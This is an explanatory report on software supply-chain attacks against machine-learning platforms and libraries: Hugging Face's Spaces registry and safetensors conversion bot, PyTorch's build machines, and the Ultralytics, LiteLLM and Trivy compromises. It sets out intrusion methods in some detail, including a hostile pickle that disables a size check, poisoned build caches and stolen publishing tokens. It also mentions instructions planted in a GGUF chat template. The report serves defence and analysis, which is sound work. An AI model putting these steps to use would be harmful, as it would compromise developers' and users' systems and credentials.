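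A build machine needs more authority than a running application. The application receives requests, answers them and perhaps uses a few secrets of its own, while the build machine has to download packages from the internet and write to the registry. In a library project, it may also publish releases, using a credential that millions of users indirectly rely on. It also runs more people's code, because many dependencies execute code during installation. An operator who thinks of the build as internal may still confine it less strictly than the finished application.

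### Wiz's route through the Spaces build

Hugging Face had this imbalance in 2024, when Wiz tested Spaces during the same research in which it gained access to the inference service. The researchers created a Space and first put their code in the CMD instruction. The running Space was well isolated, so they moved the code to a RUN instruction.

From there they listed the machine's network connections and found one to an internal container registry, where the machine was sending the finished parts of their image. The registry also held other customers' images. The build machine's access wasn't restricted to its own customer's images, so the researchers could pull any image in the registry and push a replacement. Wiz's blog post describes the registry as shared by "more of" Hugging Face's customers, while a shorter summary in Wiz's threat database says all other customers shared it. Neither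 account reports that the researchers replaced anyone's image.

Wiz recommended requiring authentication even for internal registries and tightening limits on who can reach them. This advice suggests that the registry accepted connections from any machine on the internal network, much as SAP's file stores did. Hugging Face didn't mention the registry in its public reply, so outsiders don't know whether it added passwords, separated customers or did something else.

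### An overwritten image behind an unchanged model

Suppose a Space loads a well-known model in safetensors format at a fixed commit. An intruder pulls the Space's image, adds a few lines of code that copy every visitor's input to an outside server, and pushes the result back under the same name. The next time the platform starts the Space from the image with that name, visitors use the altered application.

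The model's repository has no new commit, the weights still have the right hash, and the Space's source code is unchanged. The Hub's malware scanner checks files in repositories, so it would not detect the altered program. That program can read the Space's secrets, change answers before they reach the visitor or load different weights. A visitor who checked the author, format and commit would not detect the tampering.

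This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through something they rely on. Read access alone is also harmful, because an image contains the application's source code, even when the Space is private.

The damage depends on how the platform chooses which image to start. An image's name normally ends in a tag, a label that the registry can reassign to new contents. If a platform records the image's digest, a hash of its contents, when the build finishes and starts only the image with that digest, overwriting the tag has no effect. Wiz doesn't specify which method Hugging Face used, so an attack on visitors through an overwritten image is plausible but hasn't been demonstrated. If the platform did use tags, visitors to any Space on that registry had to trust everyone with an account.

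### Untrusted pull requests and PyTorch's build machines

The same reasoning applies to the libraries that load models. A user who installs PyTorch receives whatever its pipeline published, and that code runs with the user's permissions before it opens any model file. Safetensors gives no protection if that pipeline is compromised, because the library that reads the safe file would be malicious.

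Open-source projects usually test a pull request automatically, which means running a stranger's code before a maintainer has read it. GitHub reduces the danger by requiring approval, by default, before tests run for a first-time contributor. It also runs most jobs on machines that it starts for one job and then deletes, as DevClass explains. A project can instead supply its own build machines, called self-hosted runners, and use the same one for many jobs. GitHub recommends self-hosted runners only for private repositories.

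PyTorch ran jobs from its public repository on its own machines. The security researchers John Stawinski and Adnan Khan tested this set-up in summer 2023 and published their work in early 2024. They first fixed a typo in PyTorch's documentation. After a maintainer accepted the correction, GitHub treated them as past contributors, whose later pull requests could run jobs without approval. They then opened a draft pull request that ran their program on three of PyTorch's machines, where it kept running after the job ended.

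The researchers then waited for an ordinary PyTorch job to run on one of those machines. The job left a temporary token on the disk with permission to write to the repository, and the researchers copied it. They used it to add Stawinski's name to the title of a PyTorch release and to delete the logs of their activity. They also planted code in a script that another workflow used, started that workflow, and obtained two long-lived tokens with access to more than 93 of the organisation's repositories. A similar step gave them keys to the Amazon storage that held PyTorch releases.

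According to SecurityWeek, this class of attack could have let an intruder inject malicious code into PyTorch's repository. The researchers did not do this, so no version of PyTorch was affected. They reported the problem to Meta on 9 August 2023, and on 16 October Meta told them it considered the issue mitigated. The total exposure is unknown, but another researcher had run code on one of PyTorch's machines earlier that year.

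TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, had the same weakness as PyTorch. Praetorian, a security company, found that an attacker could use a malicious pull request to take over TensorFlow's build machines and, from there, its releases on GitHub and PyPI. Google accepted the report as a critical supply-chain flaw.

### Ultralytics: a poisoned cache and a forgotten token

In December 2024 criminals used a related method on Ultralytics, a popular library for recognising objects in images. They got in through `pull_request_target`, a GitHub trigger that starts a job in response to an outside pull request but gives the job the main repository's permissions and secrets. GitHub designed the trigger for harmless chores such as labelling pull requests. It becomes dangerous when the job runs anything the outsider wrote.

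Ultralytics' workflow inserted the name of the contributor's branch into a command. On 4 December an account called openimbot opened two pull requests from branches whose names contained commands, and the build machine ran those commands. In August, Khan had warned Ultralytics about a flaw of this kind. The developers fixed it the same day and reintroduced it ten days later, according to the timeline in Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

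The attacker's job couldn't publish a release directly, but it could write to the build cache, where jobs save files so that later jobs needn't download or rebuild them. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* that a `pull_request_target` job runs as the repository's main branch, so other jobs can restore what it saved, and GitHub doesn't show that the entry came from a job with untrusted input. Ultralytics' genuine release job restored the poisoned files and built them into the package, which then secretly mined cryptocurrency on users' computers.

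| Version | Published (UTC) | Removed (UTC) | Time available | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | 5 December, 09:15 | 12 h 24 min | Poisoned cache |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | 5 December, 13:47 | 1 h | Poisoned cache |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | 7 December, 10:08 | 8 h 27 min | Old publishing token |
| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | 7 December, 10:09 | 7 h 42 min | Old publishing token |

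PyPI offered a malicious version of Ultralytics for almost 22 hours in total, counting the overlap between versions on 7 December once. A maintainer started the release of 8.3.42 himself. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* describes it as a mitigation release, so people who updated quickly may have thought they were safe. Wiz suspects that the size of the pipeline (11 workflows with tens of runs an hour) helped the change go unnoticed.

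Ultralytics had already adopted a way of publishing that needs no stored password, but an older PyPI token was still available to the workflow. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) attributes the last two malicious releases to that token. The first two, 8.3.41 and 8.3.42, came through the project's normal workflow and had signed build records, so they looked properly built. The last two had no such records, which helped investigators distinguish the two routes.

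Users noticed the miner because it kept their processors busy, and Google's Colab service began blocking accounts within hours. A program that only copied passwords would have been much harder to notice.

### LiteLLM: malware through a security scanner

A program of that kind reached PyPI in March 2026 inside LiteLLM, a library that lets other programs call many companies' language models through one interface. LiteLLM doesn't load weights itself, but AI frameworks commonly install it as a dependency. The problem started two steps earlier in the supply chain.

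Projects usually refer to an action by a tag, and anyone with write access to the action's repository can move the tag to different code. An attacker exploited this in March 2025. Nesbitt traces the attack to a flawed workflow at a project called spotbugs, from which the attacker took a maintainer's token. The token also worked at reviewdog, a set of code-review tools, where the attacker moved a tag to malicious code. An action from a group called tj-actions used that code, and a second tj-actions component used that action. About 23,000 repositories referred to the second component by tag, and few of their owners can have known that they relied on spotbugs.

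Trivy, a widely used security scanner from Aqua Security, had a similar fault. Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) traces the theft of Trivy's secrets to a misconfigured `pull_request_target` workflow. Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once. Three weeks after the first break-in, the attacker used leftover tokens to move 76 of 77 version tags, so even users who had chosen an old version they considered safe ran a credential stealer.

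LiteLLM's pipeline ran Trivy to check for security problems. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, name three causes of what followed in *Security Townhall Updates*.

- All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, so the scanner could read what the release step needed.
- The passwords for publishing to PyPI and to container registries were permanent and stood in environment variables.
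- The pipeline fetched Trivy without fixing a version.

With the PyPI credential, the attacker could skip the pipeline and upload packages directly. LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 appeared on 24 March 2026, the first at 10:39 UTC, and searched users' machines for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials. The public source code was never altered. People who ran the official container image weren't affected because its build pins each dependency to a specific version, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026).

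Accounts differ on how long the malicious LiteLLM packages were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes. Daniel Hnyk analysed PyPI's download data and counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, as reported in *LiteLLM Hack* (Willison, 2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, by which time the packages would already have been gone according to the two shorter accounts. PyPI's figures deserve more weight because it ran the quarantine, but none of the three accounts explains the discrepancy.

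PyPI also used its count to estimate how many users had left the version open. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or roughly 1,700 a minute. During the attack, the malicious versions had

119,000 ÷ 152 minutes ≈ 780 downloads a minute,

or about 46% of the usual rate, in line with PyPI's estimate of 40–50%. The calculation assumes that people install at an even rate all week, and a weekday midday in Europe may be busier than average. Hnyk's figures point the same way. Of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% specified its version too loosely to rule out the malicious releases.

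FutureSearch, which first reported the malware to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that by 13:03 UTC the owner's account had closed the public warning as "not planned" and hundreds of bots were flooding the thread. An intruder who controls a maintainer's accounts can suppress warnings as well as publish packages.

The LiteLLM releases may not have caused the largest share of the damage. SOCRadar (2026), a threat-intelligence company, examined data from more than 2,500 organisations and found that 95% of them were in the data before the LiteLLM packages came out. It concludes that the attackers had been collecting credentials through Trivy for five days. eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) reports that credentials "may have" been exposed, so the 2,500 figure counts possible victims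 rather than confirmed break-ins.

The campaign continued on 27 March, when the attackers compromised versions 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 of the telephone library telnyx, according to Datadog Security Labs. PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine them. On 11 May, a separate attack put malware into version 2.4.6 of the official library of Mistral AI, a French model developer, according to a second *Security Update* (2026) from LiteLLM.

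### What reviewers found in Gradio's pipeline

Hugging Face maintains its own libraries, including Gradio, which developers use to build web pages for their models. In October 2024, more than 470,000 Spaces used it. Before releasing Gradio 5, the company hired Trail of Bits to review the library's code and build pipeline.

Trail of Bits' *Hugging Face Gradio* (2024) lists 27 findings, eight of them high severity, but none of those eight concerned the build workflows. Gradio's workflows used third-party actions without pinning them to exact versions, which the reviewers rated low severity. They rated two other workflow problems informational: a faulty condition, and a possible command injection in the workflow that deletes old Spaces. The list also includes secrets stored in two code repositories, one of them public.

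The low rating is understandable, because someone has to compromise a third-party action before the weakness matters. Attackers compromised tj-actions less than six months after the review appeared, and Trivy a year after that. A severity rating for a single project doesn't capture the chance that one intruder will reach thousands of projects through the same component.

GitHub Security Lab (2024) had told Gradio on 7 July about a more direct danger. An outsider could start certain workflows with a pull request. Those workflows triggered others with more permissions, which fetched the outsider's files. Eight workflows were vulnerable. Depending on the workflow, an attacker could have accessed a Hugging Face token, credentials for deploying Spaces, or Amazon keys. One workflow had full write access to the repository, although the Lab wasn't sure that an outsider's code would run in it.

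The Gradio team acknowledged the report on 30 July and asked how feasible it was to read secrets from a build machine's memory. The Lab sent a working demonstration the same day. Hugging Face's *A Security Review of Gradio 5* (2024) mentions both sets of pipeline problems and confirms that the team fixed everything Trail of Bits had found. It does not separately confirm that the problems the Lab reported were fixed.

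*Auditing Gradio 5, Hugging Face's ML GUI framework* (Trail of Bits, 2024) confirms the fixes for the issues the audit found. It also reports that the Gradio team added automatic security tests to the pipeline and began deploying its infrastructure automatically instead of by hand. Automatic deployment reduces the chance of mistakes but gives the pipeline more authority, which makes the security of its workflows more important.

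### Which precautions would have stopped which attacks

| Precaution | Spaces registry | PyTorch | Ultralytics | LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate registry access for each customer | Yes | No | No | No |
| A new build machine for every job | No | Yes, on the route the researchers took | No | No |
| Dependencies fixed by hash | No | No | Protects users who install the library | Yes, in LiteLLM's pipeline and for its users |
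| Publishing without stored passwords | No | In part | Only 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, and only without the old token | Probably |

**Separate registries** would have limited Wiz's researchers to their own image. A platform can instead isolate customers within a shared registry by giving each build a temporary credential for only that customer's images. This also lets customers share standard base images without being able to change them. The isolation works only if the registry checks the credential on every request.

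**Short-lived build machines** would have ended Stawinski and Khan's program when their first job finished, before anyone else's token reached the disk. They wouldn't have helped Ultralytics, because the cache is designed to persist after the machine is gone. At LiteLLM, one run was enough to expose the secrets, because the scanner ran alongside them. A better remedy there is to run tests, scans and publishing in separate environments, as LiteLLM has since begun to do. Projects that test on special hardware may find it impractical to replace the machine after each job, but they can at least require approval for every outsider's pull request.

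**Pinning** a dependency means fixing the exact version a build will use. A version number or tag is a weak pin; 76 Trivy tags, for example, were moved. A hash of the contents is stronger. Nesbitt found that 91% of PyPI packages that use outside actions refer to at least one by a movable tag. Even a commit hash can be unsafe on GitHub, which stores a repository and all its copies in one pool. A hash from a stranger's copy can therefore work under the original project's name, so whoever pins it should check that the commit was ever part of the original.

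Pinning also keeps old flaws in place until somebody updates. PyPI recommends a cooldown, a setting that makes the installer ignore releases newer than, for example, three days. The longest exposure among the Ultralytics, LiteLLM and telnyx releases was about 12 hours, so a three-day wait would have kept out all of them. But a cooldown only helps if somebody finds the malware during the wait. High load on users' processors revealed the Ultralytics miner, and if everybody had waited three days, that signal would have come three days later. Security companies reduce this problem by scanning new releases without waiting for users to install them. A cooldown also needs an exception for urgent security fixes.

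**Publishing without stored passwords**, which PyPI calls Trusted Publishing, replaces the permanent token with a check at release. GitHub or another build service confirms which repository and workflow are running, and PyPI issues a credential that soon expires. With this system, a scanner that searched LiteLLM's environment variables would have found no PyPI token there, provided that the scanning step couldn't request its own credential. At PyTorch, temporary keys would have been less useful to a thief, but the researchers could run code inside a workflow that was allowed to use them.

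In April 2026, a two-day-old account commented on an old pull request at elementary-data, a PyPI project. A workflow treated the comment as a command, and the attacker used the workflow's own token to start the project's normal release process. Within ten minutes, a malicious package was on PyPI without any maintainer's approval. PyPI suggests requiring a person to approve each release, which would have stopped this one. It would not have stopped Ultralytics 8.3.42, because the maintainer wanted to release that version.

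Nesbitt concludes that package indexes have moved trust from thousands of maintainers' passwords to GitHub Actions, a single service with weak default settings. Trust is indeed concentrated there, but leaving permanent tokens in pipelines would not change that, because an intruder in the workflow could steal those too and use them for months.

A free tool called zizmor easily detects many of the underlying mistakes in workflows. Nesbitt reports that it flags at least one root cause of every GitHub incident he examined, and it had marked elementary-data's workflow as high-risk three weeks before the attack. GitHub announced measures in March 2026, including a lock file for actions and a policy that can ban `pull_request_target`, but projects must switch them on. GitHub's staff argue that stricter defaults would break existing workflows. Nesbitt answers that the existing workflows are the problem,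 at least in public repositories whose packages millions of people install. His argument is persuasive because the people who bear the risk of a loose default are mostly users who have never seen the workflow.

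## Conversion bots: automated services that rewrite models

Much like a build pipeline, a conversion bot takes a file from a repository, makes a new file from it and publishes the result with a stored credential, but its input comes from strangers. Hugging Face's bot, SFconvertbot, converts pickle files to safetensors files. Hugging Face set it up to make the Hub safer, but to convert pickle files the bot has to open them, and the company warns users about such files.

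### Reading an unsafe file to make a safe one

The Transformers library used to save weights as pickle files by default. Version 4.35.0 changed the default to safetensors, according to the release notes in Hugging Face's *pypi transformers 4.35.0*. The change applied to new models saved with the library but not to those already on the Hub, many of whose owners no longer checked their repositories. A service can convert these older models on request without waiting for their owners. Hugging Face also tells owners in its standard message that the converted files load much faster.

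Getting the numbers out of a pickle usually means running its instructions, including any hostile ones. A conversion service loads the pickle once so that later users don't have to, which moves the danger from their computers to the service. PyTorch cites a real case in which a ByteDance intern attacked large training runs by inserting code into checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

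The code of a sister Space for large models on Hugging Face shows how conversion works. The program downloads the pickle file, loads it with PyTorch and saves the arrays as safetensors. It then reads the new file back and compares each array with the one in memory. If they all match, it opens a pull request with a fixed title.

A file from an honest conversion can have fewer arrays than the original and still be correct. A pickle can hold one array under two names, for example when a language model uses the same table for both input and output words. The converter stores the array under one name and notes the other in the new file's header.

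The final comparison catches ordinary mistakes but doesn't protect against an attack. It runs inside the program that has just executed the pickle's instructions, so hostile code in the pickle can change the comparison or the arrays before the comparison runs.

### The 2023 audit had already found the flaw

Two Trail of Bits consultants identified this danger in March 2023, during the same week-long review of safetensors that uncovered the polyglot files. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain et al., 2023) reports that the project's conversion script loaded pickles without any restriction. It describes how an attacker could upload a hostile model to the Hub and gain control when the Hub converts it.

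They rated the attack as easy but left its severity undetermined, because they didn't know whether Hugging Face ran the script on the Hub or what protected it there. Hugging Face could have told them, but the final report of 3 May still gave no severity. EleutherAI's reassuring public summary was accurate about the library. The conversion script was in the same repository, but most users don't install it.

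The auditors recommended that Hugging Face add a warning in the short term and, in the long term, switch to PyTorch's restricted loading mode or remove the script. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and Dahlgren and colleagues marked the finding as resolved.

That remedy suits a person who runs the script by hand, because they can read the warning and stop, but a hosted service runs the script with no one there to read it. The warning in the sister Space's script even includes advice to use Google Colab or another hosted solution for files the user distrusts. This is sensible for protecting the user's own computer, but it sends the most suspicious files to shared services.

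### What HiddenLayer tested

HiddenLayer (2024) published its study of the conversion service, *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, on 21 February, a little over nine months after the audit report. Anyone could enter the name of a public repository, and the service would convert its PyTorch file if the file had the standard name. According to the study, the hosted version used the same unrestricted loading function as the script.

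The researchers first tested a copy of the converter on their own machine. They took AlexNet, an older image-recognition model, and added code that printed a short greeting. The code ran, but the conversion then failed because the old and new files differed in size by more than 1%. The converter checked the sizes only after loading the pickle, so the researchers had the pickle replace the check with an unrelated function that raised no error. The conversion then succeeded.

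They then submitted the altered model to Hugging Face's live service, and SFconvertbot opened a pull request for it. They also made a model send a web request to an address they controlled. The request came from the machine running the converter, so code inside the service could send data out.

The converter's source code showed that the bot's access token was in an environment variable, where code from a loaded model could read it. HiddenLayer says that it did not take the token and that it stopped after confirming its findings.

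To test persistence, the researchers built a small application in their own Space with Gradio, the toolkit that the converter's web page used. The application ran whatever code a visitor entered and then printed a greeting. The researchers replaced the greeting function, refreshed the page and found that their change was still in place. On the real converter, the equivalent target would have been the function that saves the finished file.

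| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| A hostile model can run code and get past the size check | Shown on a local copy; the live service then converted the same model |
| Code in the converter can contact an outside server | Shown on the live service |
| The bot opens a pull request for a hostile model | Shown on the live service |
| A change to the running program survives for later requests | Shown on the researchers' own Space |
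| An attacker can take the bot's token and act as the bot | Inferred from the source code and the live tests |
| An attacker can alter other users' models or collect their tokens | Inferred from the persistence test |

The inference that the token could be stolen is strong, because the code ran in the same environment as the token and the network connection worked. Only the theft itself was not demonstrated. The evidence that an attacker could alter other people's models is weaker, because the test Space ran typed commands instead of loading models, and the live converter might have restarted between jobs. Still, web applications of this kind normally keep one program running for all visitors, so the attack was likely to work.

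Persistence would have mattered most for private models. Users had to give the service an access token to convert a private model, because the bot couldn't otherwise see the repository. HiddenLayer's *Supply Chain Vulnerability Impacts Millions of Users on the Hugging Face Platform* lists these users among those at risk. An attacker with such a token could have read every private model and dataset that the user could read.

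### Is the bot a confused deputy?

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Suppose a compiler has permission to write to a company's billing file so that it can record each user's running time. A user without access to that file asks the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrites the billing records. This takes no break-in or stolen password, because the compiler uses the permission it was given for recording running time to carry out the user's request.

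Strangers can already open pull requests on most public repositories, so getting SFconvertbot to open one gives them no new permission. The bot's advantage is its trusted name. HiddenLayer gives the example of a Google image model for which Google had accepted only the bot's pull request and had rejected someone else's change to the description file. The Transformers library and the demonstration boxes on model pages can also use the bot's files before an owner has approved them.

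The definition fits an ordinary conversion only loosely. The stranger chooses the repository and the bot publishes the result under its name, but the weights still come from the owner's file. The definition fits better in HiddenLayer's live test, where the researchers got the bot to publish a file that its size check should have rejected, with the usual assurance that the file was equivalent to the original. They already had full rights over their own repository but lacked the bot's endorsement, which the test gave them.

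An attacker who steals the bot's token can log in as the bot and choose both the repository and the contents, without having to trick the bot.

A platform can deal with a confused deputy by limiting what a request can make the program do. For example, it could convert a model only when the model's owner asks, although that would leave abandoned models unconverted. This limit would not have stopped HiddenLayer's attack, because the attackers would have owned the malicious repository themselves. The only protection against that kind of token theft is to keep the token away from any program that loads a pickle.

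### Reach is not compromise

HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions by SFconvertbot. It also found that, among the ten most downloaded models from Google and the ten from Microsoft, those that had accepted a change from the bot had a combined 16,342,855 downloads in the previous month. One Google image model accounted for 3,836,972 of those.

These figures describe how far a malicious conversion could have spread. To estimate how many downloads actually delivered an altered file, one would need two more numbers:

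altered downloads = D × s × c

Here D is the number of downloads, s is the share of them that used a converted file, and c is the share of those files that an attacker had altered. HiddenLayer measured D but not s, which is below one if some people still downloaded the pickle. It had no evidence that c was above zero, and it reported no sign of compromise in the Google model. If c is zero, the product of the three is zero for any value of D.

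HiddenLayer mentions that Google and Microsoft had 905 models on Hugging Face between them, but only some of these had accepted a change from the bot. The study supports the claim that millions of downloads depended on a service that an attacker could probably have taken over. The press release's headline makes a stronger claim, that the weakness "impacts" millions of users.

HiddenLayer asks whether somebody had already carried out the attack before its test. The question is reasonable because the flaw had been public since the audit and the attack was easy. An attacker could also have used the bot's name on just one well-chosen repository, and that contribution would have been hard to notice among more than 42,000 others.

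### Hugging Face's response and the service today

HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publication to give the company time to shut the service down or add safeguards. Hugging Face doesn't seem to have replied publicly. A thread on its forum titled "Vulnerability in Safetensors conversion space" had 599 views and no replies, according to the list of related topics under xxx777xxxASD's *How to set "Safetensors" tag manually?* (2024). The company may well have made changes privately, as it did in other cases.

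The conversion service was still running in March 2026, according to Hugging Face's *safetensors/convert*, and a staff member had updated its script about two months earlier. In June 2026, an unlabeled counter on the bot's profile page, Hugging Face's *Safetensors convertbot*, stood at 51,307. If the counter measures the same thing as HiddenLayer's figure, the bot made 8,650 contributions in the roughly 28 months after HiddenLayer's count, or about 310 a month. It had made more than 40,000 in roughly its first year. One would expect a slowdown of that size once most authors upload safetensors themselves.

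It is harder to establish whether HiddenLayer's attack would still work. The script in the sister Space doesn't specify a loading mode, so the result depends on which version of PyTorch the Space installs. A version that restricts loading by default should reject a model like HiddenLayer's, but an older one would run the code inside it. That Space showed a runtime error in June 2025, so it probably wasn't converting anything then. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have said whether the main service still keeps the bot's token in the same environment as the code that loads pickles.

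Reading the published script doesn't settle the question either, because there are two copies of it. Cyrilvallez (2025), a Hugging Face maintainer, copied a change from the Space's script to the one in the safetensors repository in September, and mentioned having previously thought that only the Space had one. The auditors had examined the repository's copy, so if the two differ, users can learn little from that audit about the service, which runs the Space's copy.

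Another contributor to that discussion, Narsil, opposed distributing the script as part of the library because "it has knowingly some gaps". The context suggests that these gaps are models the script can't handle, rather than security flaws. Users had reported such problems before. By mid-2024, thread titles on the converter's Hugging Face discussion page included complaints about a missing weight and about a Llama 2 model whose output changed after conversion. The titles don't show what caused either problem, but an owner who merges a bot's file without running it relies on a script that its maintainers regard as a tool for particular cases.

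### How Transformers came to load unapproved files

Transformers used to return an error if a user insisted on safetensors and the repository contained only a pickle. Hugging Face changed the library, at first only for this case, to look for a conversion rather than "crash just yet", in the words of the commit note. The change did not apply to gated repositories, whose owners decide who may download the files.

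The library's source code sets three conditions for reusing an existing pull request instead of requesting a new conversion:

1. The pull request is open and has the bot's standard title.
2. It builds directly on the latest commit on the repository's main branch.
3. For a public model, SFconvertbot opened it.

The second condition partly solves the problem of outdated copies. If the author changes anything on the main branch, the bot's old pull request no longer matches and the library requests a new one. This doesn't help once an owner has merged a conversion, because the library then finds the old safetensors file on the main branch and doesn't request another conversion.

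According to a comment in the code, the third condition is there to prevent security breaches. In one version, the code compared the author's name with "SFConvertBot", but the account's name is "SFconvertbot". The comparison is case-sensitive, so even a genuine request from the bot failed it and the library asked for another conversion. A later version uses the correct spelling. Even a working check only confirms which account opened the request, so a thief with the bot's token would pass it.

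The request to the conversion service also includes any access token that the user's program has passed to the loading function. A user could therefore send a credential to the converter without visiting its web page, or perhaps without knowing it exists. An attacker who had made a lasting change to the service, which HiddenLayer considered possible, could have collected these tokens as well.

Loading a bot's unapproved safetensors copy may be safer than loading the author's pickle, which could run any code on the user's computer. The copy requires the user to trust more parties, but through the file they can change only the weights. The copy is clearly the better choice when the model's author is unknown. The decision is closer for a model from a well-known laboratory, which is unlikely to have planted malicious code. A user can also load the laboratory's pickle in PyTorch's restricted mode,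 which provides the original weights with little of the original danger and so removes part of the case for automatic conversion.

The official documentation gives users little help with this decision. Hugging Face's September 2026 guide to loading models, for Transformers 5.17, states that the library loads safetensors files "if they're available". It doesn't mention the bot, its pull requests or automatic conversion, so users can't tell from it whether this version still uses them. Hugging Face's *Environment Variables*, from June 2026, lists two settings, both for loading files in parallel, and no switch for conversion. The code may contain a switch that this page omits, but most users would not find it.

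The feature also made an outside service part of loading a model. In one thread on the converter's discussion page, a user reports that models without safetensors no longer loaded offline with version 4.40.0. The thread's title doesn't give a cause, but one plausible explanation is that the library was trying to contact a conversion service.

### Copies, desktop tools and GGUF

Anyone can duplicate a public Space, and several people have duplicated the converter. One copy on Hugging Face, *Fihade/convert*, has nine commits, far fewer than the original, and its script is less than a third as long. A duplicate's code doesn't change unless its owner updates it, so flaws fixed in the original can survive in copies.

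When someone copies the bot, the copy's standard message can also name the wrong service, even if nobody intends to deceive. The text in one community copy on Hugging Face still describes the result as an automated pull request created with the official Space. Someone who receives such a request therefore has to check which account opened it.

People can also convert models on their own computers. In the forum thread *bin to safetensors without publishing it on hub?*, a user who wanted to avoid uploading anything cloned the Space's code and called its conversion function directly. This removes the bot, its token and Hugging Face's machines from the conversion, but the pickle then loads on the user's own computer, with access to all the user's files and passwords.

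A community program called *Safe and Stable Ckpt2Safetensors Conversion Tool GUI* does the same job with a graphical interface. Despite its name, it warns that it must first load the original file, which may run a pickle. Like the warning in Hugging Face's script, it recommends converting possibly unsafe files online. The program displays the first eight characters of each file's hash and notes that conversion changes the hash, so a user can't check a converted file just by comparing its hash with the one the author published.

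GGUF raises a different set of problems. It is a file format for running language models on ordinary computers, most often with the program llama.cpp. People who convert a model to GGUF usually quantise it as well, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 7 billion weights needs

7 billion × 16 bits ÷ 8 = 14 GB

at 16 bits per weight, but only about 3.5 GB at 4 bits, plus a little for the scaling factors.

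If the author has published safetensors, a GGUF converter can start from that file without loading a pickle. The user still has to trust the converter, perhaps more than when converting to safetensors. Quantising rounds the weights, so even a faithful copy differs from its source, and the exact comparison in Hugging Face's script would always fail. A GGUF file also contains the tokeniser, which splits text into the units that the model reads, and often a template that arranges the messages of a conversation. A dishonest converter could add an instruction to the template without changing the weights.

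SFconvertbot's copies appear in the author's repository under the author's name, whereas volunteers usually publish GGUF copies in their own repositories, where users can see who made them. However, the author cannot accept or reject a volunteer's copy, and a popular volunteer can come to supply models to many people without holding any formal position.

Hugging Face also plans to automate the conversion of model code. The company's *Transformers v5* describes a tool that compares a new model's code with existing designs. Hugging Face wants the tool to open a draft pull request that adapts the new model to the Transformers library. Code can do more damage than weights once it is part of a widely used library, but a reviewer can read it line by line, which is impossible with billions of weights.

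### A converter in three parts

HiddenLayer concluded that a sandbox is a good first step, but arbitrary code should not run in the same application that provides an important community service. A platform can follow this advice by splitting the converter into three programs on separate machines.

1. The intake program receives the request, looks up the exact commit and downloads the pickle. It never loads the file.
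2. The loader starts in a new virtual machine with no network connection and no token. It reads the pickle, writes the arrays to an output disk and stops. The platform then deletes the machine.
3. The publisher holds the bot's token. It checks the loader's output and opens the pull request, and it never reads a pickle.

With this design, HiddenLayer's model could still have run code in the loader, but the loader would have held no token and had no way to send a web request. The code could have disabled any check inside the loader, but not one that the publisher runs on another machine.

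Deleting the loader after each conversion also stops a hostile file from tampering with later ones. Suppose a service converts 100 models a day in one program that it restarts every night. A hostile file that arrives at a random time could tamper with an average of 50 later conversions. If each model gets its own loader, that number falls to zero, provided that the file cannot escape the virtual machine.

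The publisher needs strict rules so that it doesn't become a confused deputy too. It has to take the destination repository's name from the intake program's record and ignore any name in the loader's output. Otherwise a hostile pickle could cause the publisher to send its file to someone else's repository. The publisher should also accept only weights files under a size limit, and state in the pull request which commit the loader converted. A token that can only open pull requests would limit the damage if an intruder still reached the publisher.

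The publisher still has to read a file that hostile code may have written, so it depends on the safetensors library to handle malformed files safely. In 2023, Dahlgren and colleagues rated the library's handling of data as weak. They found, among other things, that a calculation of array sizes could overflow, meaning the result could be too large for the space reserved for it. Hugging Face fixed this. A format that stores only numbers makes such flaws less likely and easier to find, but programs that read it can still have them.

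Separation can't guarantee that the converted weights are the right ones. A pickle that can run code may detect that it is in a converter and produce harmless weights there, but different ones on a user's computer. The converted file would be safe to use, but it would not be equivalent to the original, even though the bot's message promises that it is. Separation at least confines the problem to the author's own model, where the author could publish bad weights anyway.

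PyTorch's restricted mode largely closes this gap. According to PyTorch, it replaces the ordinary pickle reader with one that imports nothing and calls only functions on an approved list, which covers what a plain set of weights needs. A pickle then can't behave differently depending on where it is loaded. A cautious service would use this mode inside the isolated loader and refuse any file that needs more. It would be unable to convert some unusual models, whose users would have to find another source or load the pickle in a sandbox themselves.

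The extra machines make conversion slower and more expensive. At 1 GB a second, copying a 14 GB model from the loader to the publisher takes 14 seconds, and the platform also has to start a virtual machine for each job. The delay hardly matters when an owner requests a conversion and comes back later, but it matters more when Transformers makes the request, because the user's program then waits until the new file is ready.

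## Secrets in hosted applications and how they leak

Most hosted applications that need a secret get it from an environment variable, as the conversion bot got its token. A chatbot in a Space may need a key for a company's language model, a password for the database of past conversations and a token for a private model. Its owner has to trust the platform, and every program that runs in the same environment, with all three.

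### From the settings page to the running program

The owner of a Space enters configuration values on its settings page, either as variables or as secrets. According to Hugging Face, variables are public, and the platform copies them into any duplicate of the Space. An owner who enters a password as a variable has therefore published it. The values of secrets stay private, but their names are public so that anyone who duplicates the Space knows which secrets to supply.

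*Your Space is My Zone* (Gu, Pu and colleagues, 2026) examined 972,546 public applications on the hosting platforms Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope. On Hugging Face, 132,853 Spaces (about 14%) used a total of 253,755 secrets. Hugging Face and ModelScope supply secrets to applications as environment variables, while Replicate includes them in the requests it sends to the application's web server.

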